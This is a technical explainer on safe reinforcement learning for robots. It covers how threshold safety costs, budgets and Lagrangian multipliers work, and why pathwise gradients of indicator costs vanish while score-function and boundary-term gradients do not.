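# Threshold safety costs in reinforcement learning: why their gradients vanish and how policies are trained on them

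## Safe reinforcement learning and the two ways to estimate a policy gradient

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts in an environment, usually a simulator, a reward function scores the outcome, and a training algorithm changes the controller to make high scores more likely. In safe reinforcement learning, the controller must also limit harm, so it should score well while rarely or never doing things such as driving into an obstacle. Engineers often express this limit as a threshold on something they can measure, such as staying at least half a metre from people, and assign a fixed cost to every moment when the measurement falls below it. Such a threshold cost is easy to write down and check, but one of the two standard ways of working out how the controller should change doesn't work with it.

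Suppose a small wheeled robot must drive across a flat floor to a goal without entering a circular zone. The zone is only marked on the ground, so the robot can physically drive through it. The *state* s_t is the list of numbers that describes the situation at step t, here the robot's position, heading and speed, and the locations of the goal and the zone. The *action* a_t is what the robot does next, given here by one number for turning and one for driving forwards. The *policy* π_θ is the rule that turns a state into an action. In current work it is nearly always a neural network, and θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. Policies are usually somewhat random during training, with π_θ(a|s) giving the probability of action a in state s. The robot therefore tries slightly different actions on each run, and the algorithm can compare the results.

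An *episode* τ is one complete run. Its *return* R(τ) is the sum of the rewards r_t received at each step, such as the distance gained towards the goal. Many papers also weight later rewards less, using powers of a discount factor just below 1. This complicates the formulas but doesn't change how gradients behave at a threshold.

### A reward and a budget

A second signal, separate from the reward, represents the marked zone. Let the safety margin m be the robot's distance from the centre of the zone, and let the threshold δ be the zone's radius. At each step the environment returns a cost c_t, which is 1 if m is below δ and 0 otherwise. The episode cost C(τ) is the sum of these costs, which here is the number of steps the robot spends inside the zone.

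The usual framework for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), like most papers in the field, credits to Altman's work of 1999. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Write J_R(θ) for the expected return and J_C(θ) for the expected episode cost, both averaged over the episodes that the policy with parameters θ produces. The problem is then

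$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta)\le d,$$

where d is the budget, a number that a person chooses. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set d to 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps in Safety Gym, their suite of robot tasks, whose default costs are also zeros and ones. Their robots could therefore be doing something unsafe for 2.5% of the time, on average, and still pass.

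Most training algorithms do not handle a constraint directly. They fold it into a single objective, the Lagrangian, with a multiplier λ ≥ 0 as the weight on cost:

$$L(\theta,\lambda)=J_R(\theta)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\theta)-d\bigr).$$

Training raises L by changing θ, and after each batch of episodes it moves the multiplier by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d)\bigr),$$

where η is a step size and Ĵ_C is the average episode cost in the batch. If the robot overspends its budget, λ goes up; if it underspends, λ comes down, but never below zero. From the policy's side this is ordinary reinforcement learning on the adjusted reward r − λc, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) puts it, with λ changing in parallel. The multiplier update uses only the measured cost. It involves no derivative of the cost at all, a detail that matters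 below.

A known weakness of this scheme is that the multiplier λ lags behind the cost. It adds up past overspending, so it is still high after the cost has come down and still low when the cost starts to climb again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identified this as integral control, which tends to overshoot and oscillate. They damped the oscillations by letting λ also respond to the current excess and its rate of change. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, still found oscillations and frequent violations with both the original and the PID versions, and reported up to 74% fewer violations with a different controller. A policy can therefore exceed its budget many times while λ is settling, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*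 (2026) warns against mistaking the method for a hard safety filter.

### Why not a fixed penalty?

Subtracting a fixed penalty for each unsafe step would be simpler than using budgets and multipliers. Ray and colleagues object that a designer knows what level of safety is acceptable but not which penalty produces it, and has no way to convert one to the other before training. A penalty that is too small gives an unsafe policy, while the robot may learn nothing useful if the penalty is too large. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the suite, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is worth the fines. Under a constraint, the designer sets the acceptable collision rate and training finds the fine that produces it.

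The robot example shows how poorly penalties can map to budgets. Suppose the robot can go straight through the zone, for a return of 10 and a cost of 10, or around it, for a return of 6 and no cost. The budget is 5. With a penalty of w per unsafe step, the direct route is worth 10 − 10w and the detour 6, so the robot goes through the zone when w is below 0.4 and around it when w is above 0.4. The best policy within the budget chooses each route half the time, for an expected return of 8 and an expected cost of 5. No penalty makes this policy the unique optimum. At w = 0.4 it ties with every other mixture of the two routes, and this value of w doesn't depend on the budget.

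Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a one-variable example with the same shape: minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε lies between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. A penalty weight below 1 always produces x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and a weight above 1 always produces x = 0, which is stricter than necessary. They also describe a network-compression task that required removing half the parameters. A bisection search for the weight took seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of that target, while a constrained method can do so in one. A fixed penalty is the special case of the Lagrangian method in which η is zero, so λ stays constant.

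These examples make the multiplier's benefit look clearer than it is. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* states that, given unlimited data, the Lagrangian approach converges to the optimal policy because constrained Markov decision processes have no duality gap, meaning that the best λ gives the Lagrangian the same optimal value as the original problem. This holds for the robot, since both routes make L equal to 8 at λ = 0.4. But the equal values don't determine which policy the robot should follow. In practice λ would move back and forth across 0.4 and the robot would switch between routes, each of which is wrong on its own. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe a similar problem, in which neither fixed weights nor the classical multiplier method yields the optimal policy. They feed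 λ to the policy as part of the state and keep updating it while the policy runs. On the one-variable problem, however, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the constrained answer with a multiplier, provided that its update was damped enough.

Ray and colleagues also argue that a fixed trade-off does nothing to keep the robot safe during training. This is the weaker of their two arguments for multipliers, because Lagrangian methods often exceed the safety budget during training too. The argument about the missing map holds, and it is the main reason researchers report a budget next to returns. Ramirez and colleagues limit that argument to requirements that are not negotiable. For a preference, a penalty may be the better tool.

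### The score-function gradient

Whether λ is fixed or changes during training, θ is updated in the direction of the gradient ∇J_R − λ∇J_C. The second term is the difficult one. J_C is an average over all possible episodes, which algorithms can't compute exactly, so they estimate its gradient from a batch of sampled episodes.

The older approach differentiates the probabilities of episodes and leaves the cost alone. The probability p(τ) of an episode is a product: the probability of the starting state, times that of each action, times that of each next state. Changing θ changes J_C by making some episodes more likely and others less, so ∇J_C is the sum over episodes of C(τ)∇p(τ). Since ∇p = p∇log p, that sum is again an average over episodes, and sampling can estimate it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum in which only the action terms contain θ, and what remains is

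$$\nabla_\theta J_C(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,C(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Bigr].$$

This is the score-function gradient, also called the zeroth-order or REINFORCE estimator. To compute it, one runs the robot and counts the unsafe steps in each episode. The update then makes the actions in an episode less likely in proportion to its count. The formula does not contain the laws of motion, and the cost enters it only as a number. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) therefore lists the estimator as usable with any cost that a program can evaluate, including black-box simulators. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for policies with Gaussian noise and under mild conditions, the estimate is correct on average even when the cost or the dynamics are discontinuous.

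However, these gradient estimates are noisy because a single number scores hundreds of actions, most of which had nothing to do with the outcome. Subtracting a baseline, such as the cost of the same run without random actions, reduces the noise without changing their average. Even so, these methods need enormous numbers of samples. According to *∇Mimic* (Lu and Chen, 2026), they still dominate robot learning, chiefly as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy.

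### The pathwise gradient

The other approach differentiates the episode itself. It begins by separating the randomness from the policy: instead of drawing an action from π_θ, the program draws a noise value ε_t from a fixed distribution and sets a_t = μ_θ(s_t) + σε_t, where μ_θ is the network's preferred action and σ the size of the noise. If the dynamics are a known function, s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), then with the noise held constant the whole episode is a function of θ, and the chain rule gives the slope of its cost:

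$$g_{\text{path}}=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\Bigl[\sum_t\Bigl(\frac{\partial c}{\partial s_t}\frac{ds_t}{d\theta}+\frac{\partial c}{\partial a_t}\frac{da_t}{d\theta}\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

The two total derivatives follow from each other, step by step, starting from ds_0/dθ = 0:

$$\frac{da_t}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial \mu_\theta}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial \mu_\theta}{\partial s_t}\frac{ds_t}{d\theta},\qquad \frac{ds_{t+1}}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_t}\frac{ds_t}{d\theta}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_t}\frac{da_t}{d\theta}.$$

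This is the pathwise gradient, also called the first-order or reparameterization gradient. Computing it requires derivatives of the cost, the dynamics and the policy. Suh and colleagues show that it equals the true gradient ∇J_C on average when the cost is continuously differentiable and the dynamics have no jumps.

In return, the pathwise estimator usually gives a much steadier estimate. Suppose a single action a is drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ = 1 and variance 1, and has a smooth cost a². The true gradient of the expected cost is 2. One pathwise sample is 2a, with variance 4. One score-function sample is a²(a − 1), which also averages 2 but has variance 30, or 23 after subtracting the cost of the noise-free action. However, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) recall in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* that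 chaotic dynamics can make pathwise variance explode as episodes get longer, and that jumps in the return can bias the estimate.

In practice, a program evaluates the chain rule from the last step back to the first, which is called backpropagation through time. Deng (2026) writes it out for a complete control task in *Backpropagating Through Simulation*. One backward sweep gives the derivative for every parameter, but the program must store the record of the whole episode.

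The sweep has to pass through the physics, so it requires a differentiable simulator, which computes both the next state and how that state would change with the current state and action. Many simulators can't do this. Lu and Chen note that the PhysX engine provides no such gradient, and that the standard version of MuJoCo offers only finite differences, which require running the step again with slightly altered inputs. Even when derivatives are available, a long episode multiplies hundreds of them together, and the product can explode. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues, 2022) reports a gradient norm above a million for a simulated humanoid over 1,000 steps.

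Xu and colleagues addressed this by differentiating through only 32 steps at a time and using a critic to estimate the reward from later steps. A critic is a second network, trained on sampled episodes to predict future reward or cost. A *cost critic* predicts future cost from the current state and action. Score-function methods can use it to estimate whether an action turned out worse than usual, which reduces noise in the gradient estimate. In pathwise methods, the backward sweep can run through the critic. A smooth network has a slope even where the cost it approximates has none, but how far that slope can be trusted near the threshold depends on how well the critic fits there.

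Without such a stand-in, the pathwise method gets no useful gradient from the robot's zone. The cost depends on the state only through the margin m, so its derivative with respect to the state is the derivative of the cost with respect to m, times the derivative of m with respect to the state. The second factor points away from the centre of the zone, but the first is zero at every margin except δ, because the cost is 1 everywhere inside the zone and 0 everywhere outside. Every sampled episode therefore contributes a cost gradient of zero, even when the robot drives through the middle of the circle, although changing θ changes how often that happens. Updating the multiplier requires only the count of unsafe steps, so it keeps rising as long as the robot is over budget. But it multiplies a gradient of zero, so only the reward affects the updates to θ.

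## How threshold costs add up over an episode

With m_t for the margin at step t and N for the number of steps in an episode, the step cost and the episode cost are

$$c_t=\mathbf{1}[m_t<\delta],\qquad C(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{N}c_t,$$

where **1**[·] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The average of such an indicator over many episodes is the probability of the event, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

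$$J_C(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]=\sum_{t=1}^{N}P(m_t<\delta).$$

The expected episode cost is therefore the expected number of unsafe steps. This holds even though neighbouring steps depend on each other. For example, a robot inside the zone at one step will probably still be there at the next.

A robot can use up Safety Gym's budget of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 in very different ways. One might cross the unsafe zone in every episode and spend exactly 25 steps there. Another might avoid the zone in 39 episodes out of 40 and spend all of the fortieth inside it. A third might have an independent 2.5% chance of being unsafe at each step. All three just meet the budget, with an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, but the first never completes an episode without an unsafe step, the second does so 97.5% of the time, and the third does so about once in 100 billion episodes.

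### Count, joint safe probability and worst step

The same indicators can be combined in ways that separate these robots. Since 1 − c_t equals 1 at a safe step, the product of these terms over an episode is 1 only if every step is safe. Its expectation is the joint safe probability:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\prod_{t=1}^{N}(1-c_t)\Bigr]=P(C=0).$$

Another option is to take the largest cost in the episode, max_t c_t. When each cost is 0 or 1, the maximum is 1 if any step is unsafe. This equals one minus the product, so its expectation is the probability of at least one violation. The maximum adds information only when the cost is graded, for example by how far the margin falls below δ, because it is then the size of the largest violation in the episode.

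It matters that the maximum is taken within each episode, before averaging. A weaker requirement limits only the largest probability at any single step. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, contrast it with their own stricter definition, under which the whole trajectory must stay in the safe set with high probability. The third robot shows the difference, since its risk at any one step is only 2.5%. In general,

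$$\max_t P(m_t<\delta)\;\le\;P(C\ge 1)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[C].$$

The left inequality holds because an episode that is unsafe at the riskiest step is unsafe at some point. The right inequality holds because the indicator **1**[C ≥ 1] is never larger than the count C in any single episode. Both are 0 if the episode has no unsafe steps; otherwise the indicator is 1 and C is at least 1. Averaging over episodes preserves the inequality.

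A policy that meets a budget d thus has a probability of at most d of any violation in an episode. If d is 0.05, at least 95% of episodes have no violations. If d is 1 or more, the bound is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Safety Gym's budget of 25 therefore doesn't limit the share of episodes in which a robot enters the zone, but it does limit the share with many unsafe steps. The same argument gives P(C ≥ k) ≤ d/k, so at most one episode in ten can contain 250 or more unsafe steps.

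Even a budget below 1 can be much stricter than the guarantee it provides. The expected count equals the probability of a violation times the average number of unsafe steps in episodes that have one. If that average is 20 steps, a budget of 0.05 allows violations in only 0.25% of episodes, not the intended 5%.

Discounting weakens the bound further, because a factor γ^t multiplies the cost at step t and late violations hardly affect the total. Paternain and colleagues show that, to keep the probability of a violation up to step H below α, the discounted cost must stay below αγ^H. With γ = 0.99, α = 0.05 and H = 1,000, this limit is about two millionths of the undiscounted cost of one unsafe step.

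### Costs in Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym has five kinds of unsafe element: circular zones on the ground, fragile vases, rigid pillars, buttons that the robot shouldn't press, and moving objects called gremlins. At each step, the software returns a separate cost for each kind of element with a constraint, along with an aggregate cost. Ray and colleagues kept the default 0/1 costs in all their benchmark tasks. The aggregate can be a sum, but in their experiments it is either 0 or 1. A robot that knocks a vase while standing in a forbidden zone therefore incurs a cost of 1, the same as for either mistake alone.

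*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the suite with more robots and constraints, including speed limits. Simulated walkers such as the four-legged Ant earn more reward for moving faster but incur a cost of 1 at every step where their speed v exceeds v_limit. The margin is v_limit − v and the threshold is 0. In another task, the robot earns reward for driving around a circle and incurs a cost of 1 whenever its sideways position |x| exceeds a limit. A third set of tasks uses robotic hands. One forefinger joint can turn 20 degrees either way, but the cost is 1 when it turns more than 10 degrees. In a harder version, the cost is 1 if any of three joints is out of range. This is the same as a threshold on a single margin, the smallest distance of any joint from the edge of its range.

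With ordinary PPO, the Ant broke its speed limit on about 944 steps per episode. PPO with a multiplier brought this down to about 5, well within the budget of 25, and kept 55% of the return.

### What the count leaves out

The indicator does not measure how serious a violation is. The cost is 1 both at the centre of the zone and a millimetre inside its edge. A millimetre outside, the cost is 0, although a small error in the robot's position could have put it inside. A run full of near misses therefore has the same cost as one in which the robot stays far from the zone.

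Ji and colleagues criticize Safety Gym for this loss of information. They point to the line of code that turns every positive cost into a 1, and argue that hitting a vase at different speeds should produce different costs. They also object that if simultaneous violations count as one, an algorithm trained on the total can't learn from each constraint separately. This second problem is easier to fix, because the separate signals are still available. The first problem also affects their own additions, where a walker slightly over its speed limit receives the same cost as one moving at twice the limit.

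The sum also doesn't depend on the order of the unsafe steps. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) compare two trajectories in a task where the agent must get close to the centre of a circle without entering a grey area. The trajectories have similar total costs, but the agent spends at most 8 consecutive steps in the grey area in one and 3 in the other. They argue that the long stay is more harmful, and that the agent learns more about where the boundary lies from short visits near the edge. They propose a measure that divides the longest unsafe run in each trajectory by the trajectory's length, takes the largest value in each batch, and averages over batches.

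Whether one long violation is worse than several short ones depends on the hazard. Heat damage builds up over time, so one long exposure may well be worse. But if the hazard is a traffic lane, each entry is another chance of a collision, and neither the summed cost nor the length of the longest violation measures the number of entries.

The count also depends on speed. A robot that crosses the zone twice as fast spends about half as many steps in it, so training on the count can encourage faster crossings, which is undesirable if a person might be standing there. A fast enough robot could even cross a narrow zone between two steps and add nothing to the count. Halving the simulator's time step also roughly doubles the count for the same path, so interpreting a budget of 25 requires knowing the step length.

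### Why researchers count anyway

Despite these gaps, a count has practical advantages. The designer has to define what is unsafe, but not how bad each violation is. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, note that the indicator has the same form in every problem, whereas other cost functions usually need design and tuning for each task. Anyone can check the result by counting the unsafe steps in a log. Ray and colleagues extend this to all of training by dividing total cost by total steps. They prefer this rate because a lower value means fewer unsafe things happened, though they concede that a run whose costs vary widely can have the same rate as a steady one.

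The number of unsafe steps in an episode is more informative for learning than a pass or fail. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, point out that the sum of costs, C, is zero exactly when no state in the episode is unsafe, and otherwise measures how often violations occurred. An algorithm can therefore rank an episode with 3 unsafe steps above one with 30, even though both fail. Their method sets the requirement on P(C = 0) but trains the policy on C, with a weight on cost that depends on the estimated confidence that the policy meets the requirement. They also note that the cost of a violation could vary with the state to reflect severity.

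A cost that is flat on the safe side can also be desirable. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. In their formulation, this point is the budget d. The same reasoning applies to the margin at a single step. A robot three metres from the zone is not usefully safer than one two metres away, and a cost that kept falling with distance would make the robot take pointless detours. This argument is convincing for the margin when δ already allows for errors in measurement and control, but less so for a budget of 25 when each unsafe step could injure someone.

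### A price or a budget

When the cost is a count of unsafe steps, the multiplier λ is the penalty per unsafe step, in units of return. In the earlier example, the robot gets return 10 and cost 10 by going through the zone, or return 6 and no cost by going around it. For any budget d between 0 and 10, it can mix the two routes to get a return of 6 + 0.4d, so each extra unsafe step in the budget adds 0.4 to the return.

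Paternain and colleagues write the fixed penalty as a bonus w for each safe step. If every episode has N steps, C of them unsafe, the total bonus is wN − wC, which differs from a penalty of w per unsafe step only by the constant wN. The two are no longer equivalent if episodes can end early. With the bonus, the robot gains by keeping the episode going, while with the penalty it can gain by ending an episode that has gone wrong, since it avoids further penalties.

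They also prove that, for a sufficiently flexible class of policies, penalty weights and constraints on the average safety of steps give the same set of best trade-offs. They still prefer constraints because a designer can't easily tell how much safety a given weight will produce.

### Constraining the probability instead

Chen and colleagues object to budgets on more basic grounds. Under a constraint on the expected count, every single trajectory may contain a violation, as long as the total stays small enough. In autonomous driving, they argue, even one collision is unacceptable. They therefore constrain the joint safe probability directly:

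$$\max_\theta\;J_R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(C=0)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where α is the largest acceptable probability of any violation. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise observe that robotics requirements often take this form, such as a limit on the chance of a collision during an episode, and stress that it is not equivalent to a limit on expected cumulative cost. They extended a constrained training method to handle both kinds and used it to train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone.

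The two kinds of constraint are related, however. Chen and colleagues place the probabilistic constraint between two budgets:

$$\mathbb{E}[C]\le\alpha\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;P(C=0)\ge 1-\alpha\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;\mathbb{E}[C]\le\alpha N.$$

The first implication is the bound proved above, which comes from Paternain and colleagues. The second holds because a clean episode adds nothing to the expected count, while an unsafe one has a probability of at most α and adds at most N steps. For N = 1,000 and α = 0.025, the looser budget αN is 25, which is Safety Gym's budget. So any policy that completes at least 97.5% of its episodes cleanly also meets that budget, but a policy can meet it without completing any episode cleanly.

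The robot's two routes show how far apart the three constraints can be. Let N = 100 and α = 0.05, with 10 of the 100 steps inside the zone on the direct route. The best policy under each constraint is then:

| Constraint | Episodes through the zone | Expected unsafe steps | Joint safe probability | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count at most α = 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 99.5% | 6.02 |
| Joint safe probability at least 95% | 5% | 0.5 | 95% | 6.20 |
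| Expected count at most αN = 5 | 50% | 5 | 50% | 8.00 |

The tight budget guarantees the required safety, but it is stricter than necessary and so reduces return somewhat. It may also be hard to meet. To ensure that some policy can meet it, Paternain and colleagues assume that one exists with a joint safe probability of at least 1 − α/N, which is 99.995% for α = 0.05 and 1,000 steps.

Chen and colleagues bound the return that the tight budget gives up. Let J_tight be the best return with a budget of α, J_prob the best return under the probabilistic constraint, and λ* the price per unsafe step at the tight budget. In this notation their result is

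$$J_{\text{tight}}\;\le\;J_{\text{prob}}\;\le\;J_{\text{tight}}+\lambda^*\alpha(N-1).$$

The left inequality follows from the first implication, since every policy within the tight budget also satisfies the probabilistic constraint. The right inequality comes from loosening the budget from α to αN, which allows α(N − 1) more unsafe steps. Each is worth at most λ*, because the value of an extra unsafe step doesn't rise as the budget grows. The loosened problem allows every policy that the probabilistic one does, so its best return is at least J_prob.

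In the example, the upper bound is 6.02 + 0.4 × 0.05 × 99, or 8.00, but the true value is 6.20, so the bound can be quite loose. It also assumes that the parameters θ can represent any policy, and neural networks add an approximation error. The gap shrinks as α shrinks, unless λ* grows fast enough to offset the decrease in α, which may happen when the task is hard to do safely. At α = 0 the two problems are the same.

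The probabilistic constraint also has drawbacks. Once the robot has entered the zone, the episode has failed, so the constraint doesn't penalize it for staying there. The multiplier method also has weaker theoretical support. Under the same assumptions, the count problem has no duality gap, but for the probabilistic problem Chen and colleagues prove only that the gap is at most λ*α(N − 1). Sampling methods can still estimate the gradient of the joint safe probability.

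The experiments favour the probabilistic form, but they don't all test the theory. In the most direct test, Chen and colleagues trained policies on a navigation task with five obstacles, using a range of fixed weights on either the count or the joint safe probability. They then evaluated the policies over 500 episodes. At the same joint safety, the policies trained on the probability generally earned more reward than those trained on the count. The same was true in a longer task with one obstacle and a less flexible policy.

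They also trained a simulated lunar lander to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout the landing, with a target of 95% safe landings. The unconstrained policies were safe in 84.3% of landings and those trained with a cumulative constraint in 89.0%, while two versions of the probabilistic method reached 93.3% and 95.3%. In the table, by contrast, the tight budget gives the safest policy. The policies with the cumulative constraint violated the speed limit in 11% of landings, so their expected count of violations was at least 0.11, above the budget of 0.05 that would have guaranteed 95%. The result is evidence that the probabilistic method was easier to train to the target, not that a count budget is less safe when a policy meets it.

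A similar caution applies to Chen and colleagues' results on two Safety Gym tasks. On CarGoal1, where a wheeled robot drives to a series of goals, the probabilistic method had a return of 14.62 and a safety score of 99.06%, against 7.85 and 89.38% for a multiplier method with a cumulative constraint. On PointGoal1, which uses a simpler robot, the probabilistic method had a return of 6.76, against 5.63 for the multiplier method, with standard deviations of about 6. Chen and colleagues credit the advantage to their theorem, but the theorem compares the best possible returns under each constraint, and they also changed the training algorithm in these experiments.

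## Why the derivative of a threshold cost is zero almost everywhere

### The chain rule on one episode

The first section ended with the pathwise method getting a cost gradient of zero from the robot's zone. Over a whole episode, the chain rule gives the slope of the cost as

$$\frac{dC}{d\theta}=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{dc_t}{dm_t}\,\frac{dm_t}{d\theta}.$$

The derivative dm_t/dθ, which measures how much a small change in the policy moves the margin at step t, is usually not zero. But the formula multiplies it by the slope of the step cost, which is 0 on both sides of δ and undefined at m_t = δ, where the cost drops by 1. A margin with a continuous distribution equals δ with probability zero, so all N products are zero in a sampled episode with probability 1.

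A larger batch doesn't help, because it only averages more zeros. Replacing the count with the joint safe probability or the worst step doesn't help either, since products and maxima of flat functions are also flat.

### A one-step example

The expected cost can nevertheless have a clear slope. Suppose an episode has a single step with margin

$$m=\theta+\sigma\varepsilon,$$

where θ is the distance in metres that the policy aims to keep, ε is a standard normal draw and σ is the size of the noise. Let δ = 0.5, θ = 0.7 and σ = 0.2. The step is unsafe when ε is below (δ − θ)/σ = −1. With Φ for the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and φ for its density,

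$$J_C(\theta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta-\theta}{\sigma}\right)=\Phi(-1)=0.159,\qquad \frac{dJ_C}{d\theta}=-\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\delta-\theta}{\sigma}\right)=-\frac{\varphi(1)}{\sigma}=-1.21.$$

Aiming one centimetre further away lowers the probability of a violation from 15.9% to 14.7%. Yet every pathwise gradient sample is 0, so their average is also 0. Suh and colleagues analyse the same case, a step function applied to θ plus Gaussian noise. They point out that the samples also have zero variance, so an algorithm that uses variance to measure an estimate's error would treat this one as exact.

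Suppose the robot also earns a reward of −m in training, so that it does better by going closer to the obstacle. The gradient of the Lagrangian is then −1 + 1.21λ, which pushes the robot away from the obstacle once λ exceeds 0.83. The pathwise gradient is −1 at every λ, so it pushes the robot towards the obstacle equally hard whether λ is 0 or 1,000.

### The slope of the average and the average of the slopes

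Both numbers can come from the same samples. If we draw 10,000 values of ε and keep them fixed, about 1,587 of them are unsafe at θ = 0.7. Raising θ by 0.01 makes the roughly 118 draws between −1.05 and −1 safe and leaves the cost of every other draw unchanged.

For a general increase h in θ, the change in a draw's cost divided by h is −1/h if the draw crosses the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The share of draws that cross is about 1.21h, so the average ratio stays near −1.21 however small h is. But each individual draw lies some distance from the threshold. Once h is smaller than that distance, the draw no longer crosses and its ratio is 0. The true gradient averages over draws before letting h shrink, while the pathwise method lets h shrink for each draw before averaging:

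$$\lim_{h\to0}\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{c(\theta+h,\varepsilon)-c(\theta,\varepsilon)}{h}\right]=-1.21,\qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\lim_{h\to0}\frac{c(\theta+h,\varepsilon)-c(\theta,\varepsilon)}{h}\right]=0.$$

*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* gives the dominated convergence theorem as the usual justification for exchanging a derivative and an expectation. The theorem requires a single bound, with a finite average, on the ratio of the change in cost to a change h in θ, for every small h. If the cost has a steepest slope, that slope can serve as the bound. If the cost jumps from 0 to 1, the ratios reach 1/h and no such bound exists. The score-function estimator also relies on an exchange, but it differentiates the probability density of the actions, which is smooth in θ, so the exchange is valid.

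Physicists often write the derivative of a step as a Dirac delta function, an infinitely tall spike with an area of 1. Integrating the spike analytically gives −1.21, but averaging samples does not, because no sample lands on the spike. Suh and colleagues say this convention can't be reconciled with treating an expectation as the value that sample averages approach.

A threshold can affect the gradient even though the variable has zero probability of landing exactly on it. *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (Lee, Yu and Yang, 2018) shows this with an example from variational inference, where training fits a simple distribution to a complicated one. The example fits a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and the quantity being averaged drops by 10.5 where the variable passes zero. The true gradient of the objective is −θ − 10.5φ(θ), but the pathwise gradient,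 which misses the drop, is only −θ. Following the pathwise gradient leads to θ = 0, while the objective is highest near θ = −1.45. The error is hard to notice during training because the pathwise gradient is wrong but not zero.

### The boundary term

The draws that cross the threshold account for the missing gradient. When θ rises by a small amount dθ, a margin close to δ moves by (∂m/∂θ)dθ. If the margin increases, the draws that become safe are those that lay less than this distance below δ. Their probability is the density of the margin at δ times the distance, and each of them lowers the cost by 1. Dividing by dθ gives

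$$\frac{dJ_C}{d\theta}=-\,p_\theta(\delta)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial m}{\partial\theta}\,\Big|\,m=\delta\right],$$

where p_θ is the density of the margin. This is the boundary term: the density at the threshold times the average speed at which θ moves the margin there. In the example, the density at 0.5 is φ(1)/σ = 1.21 per metre and the speed is 1, which gives the true derivative of −1.21. If raising θ reduced the margin instead, the speed would be negative and the expected cost would rise.

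Researchers in finance know this formula well because banks need the derivative of the value of contracts that pay a fixed sum if a price ends above a set level. *Stochastic Algorithmic Differentiation of (Expectations of) Discontinuous Functions (Indicator Functions)* (Fries, 2018) derives the same product of a density and a conditional average.

The expected count over an episode is a sum of probabilities, so its boundary terms also add up. With p_t for the density of the margin at step t,

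$$\nabla_\theta J_C=-\sum_{t=1}^{N}p_t(\delta)\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta m_t\mid m_t=\delta\bigr].$$

Only steps at the edge of the zone contribute. Lakshtanov (2026), in *Unbiased Monte Carlo Greeks for Discontinuous Payoffs*, proves a more general version for outcomes that depend on several thresholds at once, in which the size of the jump multiplies each boundary term. Applied to the joint safe probability, it gives

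$$\nabla_\theta P(C=0)=\sum_{t=1}^{N}p_t(\delta)\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\nabla_\theta m_t\prod_{s\ne t}(1-c_s)\,\Big|\,m_t=\delta\Bigr].$$

The product is 1 only if all the other steps are safe. A robot that drives through the zone therefore contributes to the gradient of the count at the points where it enters and leaves, but not to the gradient of the joint safe probability. Moving its entry point slightly would shorten the violation without making the episode safe.

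In a real episode, the noise is a long vector ε containing every random draw, with density q(ε). The draws that make step t unsafe form a region U_θ in the space of such vectors, and the boundary of the region is the surface where the margin equals δ. Changing θ moves this surface. Ren and Fu (2025), in *Generalizing the Generalized Likelihood Ratio Method Through a Push-Out Leibniz Integration Approach*, explain the effect with a picture of the region before and after a small move. The two versions overlap almost everywhere and the overlap cancels, which leaves a thin strip along the boundary. The width of the strip at each point is the boundary's outward speed times the change in θ. Adding up the probability in the strip gives

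$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}P(m<\delta)=\int_{\partial U_\theta}q(\varepsilon)\,v\cdot n\;dS=-\int_{m(\theta,\varepsilon)=\delta}q(\varepsilon)\,\frac{\partial m/\partial\theta}{\lVert\nabla_\varepsilon m\rVert}\;dS,$$

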